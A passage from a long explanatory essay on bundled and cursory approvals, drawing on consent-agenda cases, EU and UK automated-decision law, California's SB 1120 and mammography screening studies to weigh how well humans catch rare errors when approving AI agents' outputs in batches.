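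Reporters covered all four Flock cases because somebody objected. Flower Mound's assistant police chief said in 2023 that Flock had cameras in about 2,500 cities. Some of those cities' councils may have approved the contract on a consent agenda without discussion, and no reporter would have written about it. The four cases therefore show that staff in several places put surveillance contracts on a list meant for uncontroversial business, but they don't show how often such contracts pass without discussion or how many councils would regret approving them.

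Members sometimes raise doubts only after the vote. The city council of Sierra Vista, Arizona, adopted its consent agenda on August 28, 2025, including three resolutions that accepted deeds and granted a water easement. Council member Mark Rodriguez then said that the three had seemed more than routine and that reading the papers had left questions unanswered. Another member said they had been placed on the consent agenda by accident. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Council debates whether substantive items belong on consent agenda after routine approvals* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting that carries a warning that it may contain errors.

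Nobody in Sierra Vista claimed that the decision on the deeds was bad. Rodriguez had read the papers and had questions, as members should under the consent procedure, but still didn't stop the vote. Inexperience may have contributed, since the members wanted to give new colleagues more chances to ask questions. The Sierra Vista City Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for October 9 lists the minutes of two earlier meetings under the consent heading, and nobody disputes items of that kind.

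### Four items checked in Broward County

In 2010, Florida's Nineteenth Statewide Grand Jury was investigating the school board of Broward County, which ran the sixth-largest school district in the United States. The grand jury examined some consent items that had passed without comment. Under board policy, any spending item of up to $1 million automatically went on the consent agenda. Contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars appeared there beside resolutions supporting National Magnet Schools of America Month.

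Witnesses had told the jurors that the district paid building contractors too early. A public body normally withholds part of a contractor's payment, called retainage, until the work is finished. Under the board's policy, retainage could fall below 5 percent of the contract only if the building had a full certificate of occupancy and the superintendent or a deputy had recommended the reduction. The jurors randomly picked two consent agendas from 2008 and checked two retainage reductions on each.

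| School | Board's vote | Withheld before | Withheld after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Lauderdale High | 8–0 | $489,241 | $100 |
| South Plantation High | 8–0 | $466,341 | $93,268 |
| Apollo Middle | 6–0 | $427,890 | $25,000 |
| Boulevard Heights Elementary | 6–0 | $313,009 | $25,000 |

All four votes broke the policy, because none of the buildings had the certificate and neither the superintendent nor a deputy had recommended any of the reductions. Together they released about $1.55 million too early. Apollo Middle received its certificate almost a year after the board voted.

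The jurors audited only four retainage reductions, and all four broke the policy. If half of the board's reductions had followed the policy, there would have been only a 1 in 16 chance that four picked at random all broke it. Violations were therefore probably common among retainage reductions. The result is weak evidence about other consent items, because the jurors chose retainage after hearing complaints about it.

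The votes also show how little several approvers can add. If each member had independently had a 20 percent chance of noticing each problem, as the earlier model assumed, the chance of all of them missing all four violations would have been only about 0.2 percent. Yet nobody voted against, so the members either hadn't read the papers, which listed a temporary certificate as the reason for each reduction, or didn't mind that the policy did not accept temporary certificates.

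A limit on the size of each consent item also fails to catch costs that grow through renewals. Between 2007 and 2010 the board paid a consultant $331,000 for leadership training under a series of contracts, each of which fell below the $1 million limit and went on the consent agenda. The consultant charged $325 an hour, plus $160 an hour for his wife to take notes. When the district looked for alternatives in 2009, it got a quote of $100 an hour. The board had also enlarged the consultant's job during the training sessions and then ratified the changes on consent. A rule that checks an AI agent's payments one at a time would have the same weakness.

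A board member who knew the consultant socially had suggested the hire, and didn't disclose the connection or abstain. Wechsler considers this a general danger of consent agendas, because a member with a stake in one item can avoid mentioning that stake when the board votes on the whole list at once. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey gave up its consent agenda after a scandal over lane closures at the George Washington Bridge. Its board began to vote by roll call on matters such as leases, after the vice chairman asked whether anyone needed to withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

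The largest case in the Broward investigation was Beachside Montessori, a school that cost more than $25 million. The district built it in an area with many empty classroom seats, although staff had shown the board in October 2007 that enrolment there was falling and didn't justify a new school. Nearly all the board's decisions on the project were on the consent agenda, and the jurors thought a full public debate might have produced a cheaper plan. However, the award of the construction contract was on the regular agenda, and the board hardly discussed that either. Moving items off the consent agenda would not have been enough if the board didn't want to debate them.

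The jurors recommended a lower spending limit for consent items, more detailed descriptions, and no retainage reductions on the list. They also questioned the purpose of a consent agenda. If an item is too trivial to discuss, they argued, the board should leave it to the staff, so that one identifiable person is responsible instead of nine politicians. A company could do the equivalent by letting an AI agent make trivial changes without approval and naming an employee who answers for them. The employee would no longer have to pretend to review the changes, but would lose the chance to spot a bad one before it takes effect.

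The Broward school board is a poor guide to the average board. The grand jurors suspected corruption, and CBS News' *Broward School Board Finalizes Solutions* noted that their report was the third harsh one from a grand jury in 14 years. Some members of such a board may want an item to pass unnoticed, and a long consent agenda makes that easy. The evidence shows what people can hide in a consent agenda, but not how often honest staff overlook a harmful item.

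### A European law adopted without debate

The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states adopt laws, has its own version of the consent agenda. Working groups of officials and Coreper, a committee of the states' ambassadors, prepare the decisions. Proposals they settle go on the ministers' agenda as "A" items, while those that ministers debate are "B" items. Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the EU*, explains that the ministers adopt all the A items together at the start of each meeting, whatever its subject.

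In May 2004 the ministers agreed informally on a directive on software patents. Formal adoption should have been a technicality, but in November the Polish government announced that it could no longer support the text. On December 21 the directive was an A item at a meeting of agriculture and fisheries ministers, and Poland had it withdrawn. Agence Europe's *Vote on patenting of software is postponed* (2004) reports that one state's request was enough because the Dutch government, which held the Council's presidency, had added the item at the last minute.

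The directive came back as an A item for the fisheries ministers on January 24, 2005. Poland had it removed again, saying it hadn't finished work on its position, as the digital rights group EDRi's *Poland blocks software patents once more* reported. Over the next few weeks, the leaders of all the political groups in the European Parliament called for the proposal to be withdrawn, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The European Commission, which had drafted the proposal, refused to withdraw it.

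On March 7 the directive was on the A list for a third time. Denmark's parliament had ordered its minister, Bendt Bendtsen, to have it moved to the B list for debate. Luxembourg, which now held the presidency, refused the request. Bendtsen later said only Portugal had supported the attempt, according to EDRi's *European Council adopts software patents proposal* (2005).

Spain voted against the common position on the patentability directive, and Austria, Belgium and Italy abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Council's Common Position on a Directive on the Patentability* (2005). Six more states, including Denmark and Poland, added declarations to the minutes, so ten of the 25 governments had opposed the text, abstained or put a statement on record. The Council of the European Union's *2645ème session du Conseil* (2005) lists the directive under "other items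 approved", alongside anti-dumping measures on plastic film from India and a reduced Swedish tax on electricity. The ministers' debates that day were about economic strategy, simpler legislation and small businesses.

Jeannot Krecké, the Luxembourg minister in the chair, took responsibility for refusing to reopen the discussion. Agence Europe's *Sharp reactions to adoption of common position on computer implemented invention patents* (2005) reports his argument that the Council "could not change its mind" once it had reached a political agreement, and that Parliament's second reading was the place for changes. The argument has some force, because negotiators would have little reason to make concessions if any government could reopen a settled deal. But the agreement was ten months old, and Poland had withdrawn its support. Items are put on the A list on the assumption that nobody wants to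 debate them, and everyone in the room knew that this was no longer true of the patent agreement.

The case also shows that the right to pull an item can be weaker than described. In 1995 a British minister, Baroness Chalker, told the House of Lords that any A item a member state wished to question automatically went back for further discussion (Hansard 1995). That did not happen when Denmark questioned an item ten years later. The European Parliament's later vote was a more effective check than the right of removal, rejecting the directive in July 2005.

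### How much EU ministers leave to officials

About two-thirds of the items on a Council agenda are A items, according to the Council's guide, *The decision-making process in the Council*. Ministers may already have discussed some of them. They can debate a proposal, send it back to officials to work out the details and adopt it later as an A item. The software patents directive took a similar route.

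Researchers have therefore tried to find out who settled each proposal. According to Le Taurillon's *The Council of the EU* (2020), working groups of officials took just over two-fifths of the decisions in 2003, committees took a fifth, and ministers took about a third. In *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, Häge likewise concluded that ministers are more involved than scholars had believed, though their involvement varies a good deal between policy areas.

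How often governments pull A items is harder to find out. Baroness Chalker was asked for that number in 1995, and the government replied that the information was not readily available and would cost too much to compile.

An earlier study, *Committee Decision-making in the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2007), analyzed 439 legislative proposals to see which ones officials decided without ministers. They tended to be the less salient and more complex ones. The finding on salience supports bundling, because it suggests that the subjects people care about usually do get a minister's attention. The finding on complexity is less reassuring, because a complex proposal gives officials more chances to make a mistake, and a minister who adopts it in a single vote with a dozen others is unlikely to notice the mistake.

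## What the law asks of a bundled or cursory approval

A school board might adopt 14 items in one vote without reading them, and a manager might reject 36 job applicants with one click without reading their applications. Open-meetings laws, which require public bodies to act in public, mainly protect people's ability to find out what a board is deciding, while laws on automated decisions focus more on whether the person who approved a machine's output considered it. A careless approval can therefore be lawful for the board but bring extra legal duties for the employer.

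### A vote on unnamed resolutions

Ohio's courts have ruled on consent agendas several times because one resident, Brian Ames, has repeatedly sued over them. His first case concerned the commissioners of Portage County, who also run the county's solid waste district. On September 17, 2019, they opened their regular meeting at 9:00 a.m. and recessed it at 9:01 to meet as the waste district's board. They adopted the previous minutes and three resolutions in one vote, then adjourned in less than a minute. The commissioners had received the papers beforehand, but the public could not find out what had passed until the minutes were available.

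An appeals court saw nothing illegal in this. The Ohio Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in July 2021, in *State ex rel. Ames v. Portage County Board of Commissioners*. The justices noted that a body can break the Open Meetings Act even with the public in the room, for example by voting on secret ballots or passing notes. A vote on unnamed resolutions might be similar, since residents can watch it without learning what it decides. The justices wrote that the Act "does not appear to prevent" consent agendas in general, but they found it plausible that using one this way "constructively closes" a meeting, meaning that it in effect shuts the public out.

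No court ever decided whether the county had broken the law. Two commissioners swore that the board had stopped using the procedure. Ames had also asked for a writ of mandamus, which orders officials to carry out a specific duty. In *State ex rel. Ames v. Portage County Bd. of Commissioners* (2023), a majority of the Ohio Supreme Court held that Ames was really seeking a declaration that the procedure was illegal and a ban on using it again, neither of which a mandamus case could provide.

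Ames did win $1,000, but for a different failing, one much easier to prove than a lack of deliberation. The minutes referred to a list of $1,794.42 in spending, and the county had left the list out of the copy it sent him. In *State ex rel. Ames v. Portage Cty. Bd. of Commrs* (2023), the Ohio Court of Appeals treated the omission as a clerical error but still awarded the maximum amount.

### Dues for a lawsuit

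In his next case Ames asked for a declaration and an injunction, so the court had to rule on the consent agenda itself. In August 2022 the Columbus school board had used one to approve $91,018 in annual dues to a coalition that was fighting Ohio's school voucher program in court. The board had posted the full agenda on its website before the meeting. Its president asked whether anyone wanted to remove an item, then whether anyone wanted to discuss one. A member asked about two other items, and nobody mentioned the dues.

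In *Ames v. Columbus City School Dist. Bd. of Edn* (2024), Ames argued that there is no meeting if a consent agenda prevents discussion, because the Act defines a meeting as a "prearranged discussion" of public business. The Ohio Court of Appeals rejected this argument. It wrote that the board's procedure allowed discussion and that the Act doesn't require a body to discuss everything it votes on. The Act requires only that the public have meaningful access to the discussions that take place.

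Ames's argument would have applied well beyond consent agendas. Under the Act, a resolution is invalid unless a body adopts it in an open meeting. If a meeting required discussion of each item, a board could not validly pass any item without discussing it, even one it voted on separately. Members could also satisfy such a rule with one token remark per item, and a judge would then have to decide how much discussion was enough.

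The state supreme court declined to hear Ames's appeal in January 2025, with one justice dissenting. *In a single sentence, the Supreme Court vindicates consent agendas*, from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, presents this as a victory for public bodies. It was one in practice, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the rule rests on appeals court decisions and the supreme court's cautious wording in 2021.

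### Fourteen items in under four minutes

A committee had considered the Columbus dues in public six days earlier, but Ames's next case showed no sign of any earlier discussion. On March 13, 2023, the school board of Vermilion, Ohio, adopted the following list in one 4–0 vote, with one member absent.

| Item | What the board approved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes of two meetings |
| 2–3 | Changes to policies, including graduation requirements, and a new policy on student board members |
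| 4 | Device-management software for $33,687 |
| 5 | Interactive classroom panels for $183,883 |
| 6 | Three resignations and five retirements |
| 7–11 | Contracts and pay steps for coaches, chaperones, bus staff and others |
| 12 | A five-year contract for the treasurer |
| 13–14 | Payments totalling $1,417 to three people who had helped with wrestling and bowling |

The board had posted the agenda on the district's website. At the meeting, the vice president read all 14 items aloud and asked whether any member wanted one removed. Nobody did, and nobody discussed any of them. This part of the video lasts 3 minutes and 50 seconds, most of it presumably spent on the reading. That is about 16 seconds per item, close to the 18 seconds per request in Activepieces's example of batch approval.

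In *State ex rel. Ames v. Vermilion Local School Dist. Bd. of Edn* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the vote. The court reasoned that the board had not kept its list secret and that Ames did not allege that members had discussed it in private. Neither the lack of an earlier committee discussion nor the length of the list made a difference. Anyone who wanted to object to the panels or the treasurer's contract could have found out about them before the vote.

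Together, the rulings protect a consent agenda if the public can learn what is on it before the vote and members can have items removed, even if members don't discuss it. The judges relied mainly on publication, and no Ohio court in these cases had to consider a published list from which nobody could remove anything.

### What a published list leaves unprotected

The Ohio rule relies on voters, reporters and political opponents to check members' diligence, which they can do only if they can see what is on the list. This sometimes works, as in Flower Mound and Brentwood, where people noticed camera contracts on the consent agenda and questioned them. But the rule does nothing to ensure that members read the papers. The four payments in Broward County, which broke the school board's own policy, could have satisfied the rule if the board had published its agendas in advance.

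The courts also exercised little control over what went on the consent agenda. Vermilion's policies allowed it to include "technical corrections" to existing policies, but Ames argued that some of the changes went much further. The courts refused to consider this as a new claim because he had raised it too late. The trial court added that whether the board had broken its own policy was a separate question from whether it had broken the Open Meetings Act. A board can therefore misjudge what is routine, perhaps badly, without making its meeting a closed one under the Act. The rulings set no limit on the value of a consent item either.

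The right to remove an item can be limited. In Vermilion, a board member, the treasurer or the superintendent could ask for removal, but a resident could not. In Columbus, the board's written policy let a member request removal, but a majority had to approve the request. The judges quoted this policy and still counted the right to ask in the board's favour. A lone member in Columbus who spots a problem may therefore be able to speak about it, but cannot count on a separate vote.

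The judges also didn't specify how early a board must post its list or how much the list must explain. One of Vermilion's items read, in essence, "approve the revisions to District Policies 5112, 5112.05". A resident would have had to open the attachment to learn what those policies covered.

Batch approval inside a company would do badly on the one point that Ohio's courts take seriously, because outsiders such as the supplier in the example of the 40 record changes get no notice. Open-meetings laws don't apply to private companies, so any legal protection for the people affected has to come from elsewhere.

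### Decisions made "solely" by machine

In the European Union, part of that protection comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions where a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, any company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output unread if a person's click were always enough to make a decision human.

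Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that a "rubber-stamped" decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

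Article 22 does not mention batches, and neither it nor this advice sets a minimum time per case, so a single click does not seem to be a problem in itself. A manager who reads 36 job applications and then rejects them all with one click has considered every applicant, but one who looks only at a column of scores has probably considered none of them, even if they click 36 times.

The company may have to prove that its review was more than cursory. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. A log of names and times would not have shown these either.

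A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 could extend the article to the sorter. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores, argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court did not consider a case in which an AI model labels applications "reject, routine" and an employee nearly always goes along, but by the same reasoning, the label may be the decision.

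Article 22 protects individuals from certain serious decisions, so it would not apply to most of the 40 record changes, however carelessly the company approved them. Correcting a misspelled name has no significant effect on anyone, and a supplier that is a company has no rights under the article. The mistaken merge of two customers could fall under it if the merge led the company to cut one of them off.

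### Two applicants in the same process

Britain has rewritten its version of these rules. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, says that the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on February 5, 2026, and replaced a general prohibition and its narrow exceptions with a more permissive system that has safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

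The regulator gives an example that is close to a bundled approval. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes two people who apply for the same job. A hiring manager weighs the successful applicant's score, profile and answers. A manager also clicks the button to reject the other applicant, but only because an automated process gave a low score. The first decision had meaningful human involvement and the second may not have. So a company can't defend a batch by pointing to its careful review of other items in the same process.

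The sorter in this example also directs attention to the wrong place. The manager reads only the applications that scored well, because those are the people the company might hire. If the software wrongly gives a good applicant a low score, nobody reads that application. In terms of the earlier model, the sorter may be good at finding promising applicants while its sensitivity to wrongful rejections is close to zero.

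Employers often don't realize they are working this way. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, and the finding is the regulator's judgment of the employers' processes, not a count of unread applications.

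A British company may still reject applicants in bulk if it treats the rejections as automated and applies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. In effect, each applicant can have their own case taken out of the batch after the decision. This suits harms that people notice, such as losing a job offer, but it depends on them knowing that software was involved and thinking a complaint worthwhile. Many rejected applicants will apply elsewhere instead.

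Some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, may be a nuisance for one customer and a disaster for another. In such cases, the ICO's draft guidance advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell who would be seriously affected, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This is sensible advice for any company that has not tested whether it can make that distinction. The draft does not cover systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as declining a certain type of payment card.

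### Oversight of the system or of each output

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

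These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In general, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so approving a batch could be compatible with it, depending largely on the screen's design. The "Take all remaining" button described earlier, which also accepts rows hidden by a filter, would be hard to defend in a high-risk system, because a person can't interpret or override a recommendation they can't see. A list that showed each item with its reasons and let the reviewer reject any of them would be easier to defend. The article doesn't specify how many items such a list may contain or how long a reviewer should spend on it.

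The lawmakers did write a rule about single outputs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt. Where the rule applies, a single approval of 50 matches by one person would plainly break it.

It is less clear whether two people who each approved all 50 at once have met the rule. The rule applies to each identification, which suggests that each needs its own check, but the article doesn't specify what a check consists of or whether the second person may see the first one's answer. That could matter, since Cymek's second inspectors spent less time on each image when they could see a partner's marks. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications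 automatically.

### When only a doctor may refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further than the European rules in describing what the human reviewer must do. It applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

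A doctor could probably still submit 50 denials with one signature, since the law doesn't regulate the signature, but would first have to consider each of the 50 patients. Signing denials in bulk without opening the files, as doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly did, would be very hard to reconcile with that duty. The statute sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require the insurer to record how long the doctor spent or which documents the doctor opened. An investigator would have to infer from other records whether the doctor considered each patient at all, unless the insurer's software happened to record how each decision was made.

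The law doesn't put the same restriction on approvals, so an insurer can let software grant requests and send only the proposed refusals to a doctor. This statutory sorting step sends every mistaken refusal to a doctor because it sends all refusals, whereas software that tried to predict which refusals were mistaken would miss some.

Requiring the doctor to read every refusal makes the queue longer, since that includes the correct ones. Mistaken approvals go through unreviewed, but the insurer pays for those and has its own reasons to look for them.

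## Controlled experiments on people who check many items

A doctor who is legally required to consider each patient's file may still miss the one wrong refusal among hundreds of correct ones. Psychologists and doctors have tested how well people find rare problems in long series of items. The largest experiments were in breast cancer screening, where specialists called readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests.

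Reading cancer screening images resembles an approver's work because nearly every item is harmless, a miss can be serious, and readers often work in batches. Biopsies and cancer registries also later show researchers many of the cancers that readers missed, and councils and companies have no equivalent. But readers decide about each woman separately, so these experiments don't test what happens when someone approves 35 items with one click.

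### Misses rise when targets are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper, cites these figures and lists other tasks in which researchers have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, including searches for letters on a screen, road hazards, weapons in luggage and skin lesions. Some misses in the laboratory happen because people answer too quickly, and they can catch these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

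Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about a missed target, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work at an urban hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms with fictitious names to the normal workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognizing a planted case. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

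The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The images therefore contained enough information for a reader to find each of the 15.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, but interruptions or time pressure in the clinic might explain part of the gap. The clinic sample also included only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 44 percent. A better-controlled comparison is hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice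 at once if half of their patients had cancer.

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they rarely see, and that they stop searching sooner. This is sensible most of the time, since an employee who has approved 400 correct changes to supplier records has good reason to think that a slightly odd one is also correct. The habit also reduces false alarms. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

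An approver may also be good at finding common problems but bad at finding a rare kind. In the smartphone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted them only 27 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the study behind these figures, used data from millions of searches, but the searchers were playing a game. If its result carries over to offices, an employee who corrects a wrong phone number every day may still overlook a fraudulent bank account that appears once a year.

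Researchers have had little success removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. It also caused more false alarms.

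Making people respond more slowly did not help, which matters for software because an obvious way to discourage rubber-stamping is to disable the "approve" button for a few seconds. People who have already decided that nothing is wrong may just wait. Searching jointly did not help either, which seems to conflict with Cymek's experiments, in which pairs found more targets than single inspectors. This may be because Cymek's inspectors worked one after the other.

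### How a sorter makes the remaining harm rarer

In the worked model, about 1 in 13 of the outputs that the sorter marked was harmful, compared with about 1 in 450 of the rest. An employee who approved the rest in batches of 36 would encounter a harmful output about once every 12 batches. The experiments on rarity suggest that the employee would catch a larger share of the harmful outputs in the marked pile than in the batches, even if they spent the same time on every item.

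This supports the direction of the model's assumptions but not their size. In the model, the approver catches 5 percent of the harmful outputs in the bundle. The radiologists in the clinic caught 70 percent of the planted cancers when about 1 case in 100 had cancer, but they opened and examined every image. Someone who skims a list should do worse, but we can't estimate how much worse from these experiments.

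A better sorter makes the bundle harder to check. If the sorter marked 95 percent of the harmful outputs and still marked the same number of harmless ones, about one output in 1,800 in the bundle would be harmful, and the employee would probably miss it. The company would still be better off, because the bundle would contain on average 0.5 harmful outputs per 1,000 processed instead of 2. A falling catch rate in the bundle therefore does not by itself show that the arrangement is getting worse.

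The harmful outputs that remain are also likely to look ordinary, so an approver who reads the bundle has to find something both rarer and harder to recognize than before.

### Attention during long runs

Rarity affects the first item in a batch as much as the last, but the case for bundling usually rests on the idea that people's attention fades as they work through a list. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Partly because of such findings, airport security staff take a break from the X-ray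 screen every 20 to 30 minutes.

The CO-OPS trial, the largest real-world test of the idea, took place in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that two readers who go through a batch in the same order will both be tired when they reach the last women on the list. If the second reader starts from the other end, at least one of them should be fresh for those women.

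For a year, software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned each batch to be read by two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial involved 360 readers and covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, half of which contained 35 women or fewer. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87 percent when they were the same. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 percentage points, or one cancer per 2,000 women. Given the statistical uncertainty, any gain was at most about 0.04 points.

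The second reader could often see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a difference between the groups. But reversing the order also made no difference in the 16 centres where the software concealed that decision. About 13 percent of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, which would have made any real effect look somewhat smaller.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then checked whether the fatigue that the new order was meant to counteract had existed. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. The share of women recalled fell from 6.4 percent at the first position to 4.6 percent at the 40th. Since readers kept finding cancers at about the same rate, nearly all of the recalls they stopped making must have been false alarms.

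A batch of 35 takes less than half an hour, which may be too short for fatigue to appear. The 2024 analysis used the same data to follow readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, and it also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the next three years. The readers' ability to detect cancer did not decline. They recalled 4.66 percent of women at the start of a run and 3.24 percent by the 200th woman, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

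This part of the evidence is observational. Readers could stop when they felt tired, so the longest runs include only people who chose to continue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same falls in recalls and reading time when they compared runs of similar length, so a few unusual readers are unlikely to explain the trends. Even so, the result may apply only to people who control their own breaks.

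In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the number of cancers found did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or about 5 percent. False alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19 percent. The English readers may have called back so many women for more tests at the start that they could become stricter without missing more cancers, while the Norwegian readers had less room to do so. An employee who pulls only the most glaring errors to begin with has even less room. If that employee becomes stricter about what counts as a problem, most of the items they stop pulling may be harmful.

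These results are hard to reconcile with Turan's simulation, in which a tiring reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches only 70 percent of dangerous actions at the 40th request. The English data are compatible with a fall of at most about 7 percent by the 40th case, and even the Norwegian decline was slight. These studies don't support limiting batches to 25 items on the grounds that people stop paying attention after that.

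Approvers may still tire. Mammogram readers in England are specialists who examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, and their programme regularly audits their results. They typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's images, twice the 18 seconds per request in Activepieces's example. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners found little sign of fading attention when images came slowly or at a moderate rate, but performance declined over time when they came fast. An employee could face a similarly fast pace if an agent keeps adding requests to the queue.

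A reader who doesn't tire can perform steadily and still miss the same share of rare problems throughout a batch. Among the women in the 2024 analysis, screening found 8,761 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 within three years. Some of those had grown since the screening, but others were probably visible at the time.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also mention an earlier observational study that compared reading mammograms in batches with reading them one at a time. Batching led to fewer recalls and no change in the number of cancers found. This supports putting similar requests on one screen for a single sitting, as Activepieces recommends, but not deciding on all of them together, since no reader did that.

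### One reader instead of two

The closest test of the whole arrangement is a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which an AI system sorted mammograms before radiologists saw them. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which the AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

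The system gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists looked at the images without these marks before turning them on. For the 0.7 percent of women whose images the software failed to score, two radiologists read the images as usual. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

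*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the work saved. Counting the missed cancers took longer because the researchers had to wait for "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the interval cancer totals.

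| | AI sorting | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, estimate that the true rate with AI lies between 35 percent lower and 18 percent higher than without it. This met their original goal of showing that the rate was at most 20 percent higher.

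The gap between 80.5 and 73.8 percent in the share of cancers found at screening exaggerates how many cancers the standard procedure allowed to become dangerous. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer later. Some of the other 65 would presumably have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. The researchers found no increase in the detection of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, so the extra detection was probably useful for many women.

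### What the sorter left for a single reader

The table shows how the cancers were distributed among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The figures come from an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

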